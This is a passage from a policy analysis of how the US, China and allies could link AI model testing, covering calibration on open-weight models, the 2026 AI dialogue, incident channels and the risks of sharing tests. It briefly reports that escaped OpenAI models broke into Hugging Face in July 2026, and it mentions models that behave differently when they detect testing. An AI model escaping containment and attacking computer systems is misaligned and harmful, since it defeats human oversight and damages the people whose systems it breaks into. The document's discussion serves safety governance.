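The Network can't make a developer hand over a model, and its members don't have to accept each other's findings. It is also unlikely to admit China soon. One of CAISI's aims in the Network is to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A Chinese member would make that aim awkward. China has a possible candidate, an association of research institutes that presents itself as the counterpart of foreign safety institutes, but the internet regulator, not the association, has the power to approve public AI services.

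China has created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. It launched a year later with 29 countries and no major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI, so it is not yet a rival testing network. But some members distrust Western safety policy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments must not use safety as a reason to deny others technology.

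If the Chinese-led organisation began lending testers to members that have none, it could improve coverage in places the Network hardly reaches. Its results would be comparable with the Network's only if its testers used similar methods, which they could do by following the Network's published guidance.

The United States and China also both belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. In November its Chinese chair of senior officials, Chen Xu, announced an "important consensus" on AI issues, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). An official from the host country has a strong incentive to describe a meeting that way, so the remark is weak evidence of agreement on testing.

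### Joint tests without shared secrets

Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together, and the Network's members have run three joint exercises. Partners in a joint test see each other's tools, settings and mistakes, so governments normally run them only with friendly countries. A joint test also covers only what the partners choose to examine.

Rivals have made joint measurements before. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons but disagreed about how to check an explosion's size. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Measuring the same explosions let the two governments compare their methods without revealing how their bombs worked.

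Open-weight models could serve the same purpose as those explosions. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each have a secret hacking test. Both could download the same three models, run their own tests on them and exchange only the scores.

| | American test | Chinese test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 540 | 40 |
| Model B | 700 | 760 | 60 |
| Model C | 900 | 950 | 50 |

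The Chinese scores are 50 points higher on average. If the Chinese laboratory later gives a closed model 1,000 points, an American official can estimate that it would score about 950 on the American test. The laboratories have exchanged scores for models that anyone can download, without showing each other any test questions.

The estimate would be least reliable for the strongest closed models, which officials most need to assess. These models are stronger than any open one, so the official would have to assume that the 50-point difference also holds above the range where anyone has checked it. Calibration would help the official interpret a closed model's score, but it can't show that the Chinese laboratory reported that score honestly.

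American and Chinese testers already exchange some results by publishing them, which requires no agreement. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, can read each other's reports. But either side can stop publishing at any time, as CAISI did in 2026, and published reports usually leave out the details that would matter most to another tester.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

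American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and did not arrange a second. President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the subject. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the two sides as seeking a manageable route to long-term dialogue while they argued over advanced chips. The two governments also adopted the phrase "strategic stability" for their whole relationship. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it. Their later statements on AI should be compared just as carefully.

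On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

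Xi Jinping then visited Washington. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". By 26 September, both governments had announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

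Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would directly affect whether American and Chinese results could be compared, but he was describing an American expectation. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), he also said the two governments were still setting up the incident channel.

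On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. That day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a separate American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Zeng (2026), of China News Service, reports that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI.

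The Shenzhen meeting went ahead and lasted about an hour. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

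The table compares the American statements with two accounts from Xinhua, China's state news agency: *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Subject | American statements | Xinhua's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed | Agreed |
| A channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
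| Next round of the dialogue | By November | In November |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
| Exchanging practices for testing before release | Expected | Not mentioned |
| Humans in military AI decisions | Both leaders agreed | Only that AI should always remain under human control |

Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention the exchange on testing. The account is short and has only one sentence on AI, so the omission doesn't prove that China rejected the exchange. But it is too early to count the exchange as a commitment by both governments.

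The pace of the dialogue is also unclear. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. It suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

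The chip restrictions did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that the two governments can keep chip controls and testing separate for now. American officials have tried to do so since September. China has less reason to, because looser chip controls are among the things Xi most wants, and Beijing could withhold cooperation on testing until it gets them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among several threats to the improvement in relations.

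### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel between the US and China is useful only if both governments know when to use it. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said what each government would have to tell the other.

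Chinese negotiators seem to be thinking about the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to Chinese state television, drew on conversations with people close to the talks in *What will the US and China discuss at November's AI dialogue?* The account says the governments would have to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one fails to report. It also calls for a common definition of a "major risk", since the two sides can't coordinate their responses if they classify the same event differently.

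Governments dealt with a similar problem for nuclear power in 1986. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a convention on early notification, which the United States and China later joined. It requires a country to report the time, place and nature of an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. Such a rule would be harder to write for AI. Instruments abroad can detect radiation that a government doesn't report, but a foreign official may see a cyberattack without being able to tell that an escaped AI model carried it out.

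In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to computers in California and suspected the US government. A quick call through an incident channel, with technical evidence, could have made that dangerous misunderstanding less likely.

Security specialists already have a similar link for ordinary cyberattacks. American and Chinese government response teams both belong to FIRST, an international association whose members warn each other about attacks and software flaws. In 2019 FIRST suspended Huawei because of American export rules, so this kind of association can survive a trade war but lose some members.

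Governments can refuse to use a channel, as China did in February 2023 when the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. They can also keep quiet about their own accidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution therefore suggests starting by sharing limited information about incidents of concern, including those already publicly known, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Officials would at least learn whom to call and which terms the other side uses before they had to discuss anything secret.

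### The danger of helping a rival

The main objection to testing links between rivals is that a good test is also useful to an opponent. A classified hacking test may include unrepaired software flaws that a rival could use in an attack. Questions about biological weapons may show which steps experts consider hardest. Even a harmless test loses its value if a rival developer trains a model on the answers.

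Sharing test methods and results can also help a rival. A laboratory that explains how better elicitation raised a model's success rate may help the other side build a better agent, and exact results for an unreleased model show how far ahead its developer is. Bessent said in November that America's technological lead was its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who believes this will want to share very little.

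The selective disclosure that Canada's institute recommends answers part of the objection. A laboratory that describes its method but keeps its questions secret can publish a digital fingerprint of the questions before testing begins. If someone later accuses it of choosing questions that made a rival's model look bad, it can show the questions to an inspector both sides accept, who can check them against the fingerprint. The inspector could still find the questions unfair, but could rule out that the laboratory had changed them after seeing the scores.

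Where the rivals still distrust each other, they could rely partly on a neutral host. Singapore belongs to the Network, and its conference produced the Singapore Consensus with Chinese participation. A laboratory there could hold an American and a Chinese test, run both on the same models and release only the scores. Both governments would have to trust its staff and its computer security, and both countries' intelligence agencies would have good reason to try to break in. Developers would almost certainly refuse to give it the weights of their best closed models, which are very expensive to train. The laboratory could test those models through an interface instead, but it would have to trust the developer to connect it to the right model.

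Rivals can also share testing methods without sharing results. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposes technical exchanges about how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and how to build test environments that contain models securely. The United States would lose little and gain some protection by teaching a Chinese laboratory to build a more secure test environment, because a model that escaped in China could attack American computers. The exchange could also help the laboratory run riskier experiments, but that seems less dangerous than an environment that a model could escape.

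The objection is therefore strongest for the contents of hacking and biology tests and weakest for containment, record-keeping and reporting. This broadly fits *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which rated protocols and verification as easier for rivals to cooperate on than evaluations.

Political limits may matter as much as technical ones. After the September summit Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and shared methods are easier to defend against that complaint than common rules. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is a suitable model because he thinks the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic. Dario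 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more ambitious. He told the Security Council that governments should begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then learn to verify each other's promises and build a global alert system.

### Why mutual recognition is the most distant link

The AI certificates that come closest to mutual recognition provide little information about models. ISO/IEC 42001, another SC 42 standard, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibility and reviewing risks. China has adopted it as a national standard, and Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud have both obtained certificates. American and Chinese accreditation bodies belong to an international arrangement for recognising certificates of this general kind. But an auditor can certify a company's management without testing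 whether its model can hack into a bank's computer systems.

EU law allows a stronger link. Under the AI Act, a foreign body may certify high-risk systems if its country has a suitable agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. The rule could eventually help a Canadian or Japanese certifier of medical software. It doesn't apply to evaluations of general-purpose models, because the Act doesn't require certificates for those models.

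In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that governments certify countries instead of models. An international organisation would check whether each country enforced agreed safety standards on its developers, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how well countries supervise their airlines. Members would refuse imports of AI products from countries that failed the check. This would spare every government from testing every foreign model, but the inspectors would need access to each country's testing system, and much of the American system is classified.

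Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to recognize each other's test results after the FCC's vote against Chinese laboratories. Allies could do so sooner, perhaps starting with one narrow test that two institutes already run in the same way. Even among allies, recognition would carry a risk that the weaker links don't, because a model that wrongly passed one government's test would be accepted by every government that recognized the result.

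### Links that help comparability and links that help coverage

| Link | Comparability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary and scientific reports | A little | Very little, unless they draw attention to a neglected risk |
| Shared methods | A lot, if testers also publish their settings | No direct effect |
| Joint tests and calibration | The most | Only the models and risks tested |
| Exchanged results | None without the methods behind them | A lot, if the recipient believes them |
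| Incident warnings | None | Some, because they suggest what to test next |
| Mutual recognition | None by itself | A lot, because it frees testers for other work |

The links that rivals can most easily maintain mostly keep their test results comparable. Rivals can share methods and calibrate on open models while revealing little, and each can check the other's work by repeating it. Coverage, or how much gets tested, is harder to improve. It grows most when one government skips a test that another has already done and runs a different one, but a prudent official won't skip a hacking test on a rival's word that the model is harmless.

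Rivals could still protect some test coverage by exchanging lists of what they have tested, without the results. Suppose the American list shows only hacking tests for 20 models, and the Chinese list shows biology tests for 12 of them. American officials might not trust the Chinese tests enough to skip their own, but they would learn that neither government had listed biology tests for the other eight models and could start there. The lists would reveal something about each side's priorities, so officials would probably leave out classified work. Lists limited to models already on sale would reveal much less than a single question from a secret test.

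Some of the year's diplomacy helps neither property. The understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it, contains no tests, and the Chinese-led organisation has not yet shown that it will run any. Both may have political value, but a tester in London or Shanghai could not use either to learn more about a model.
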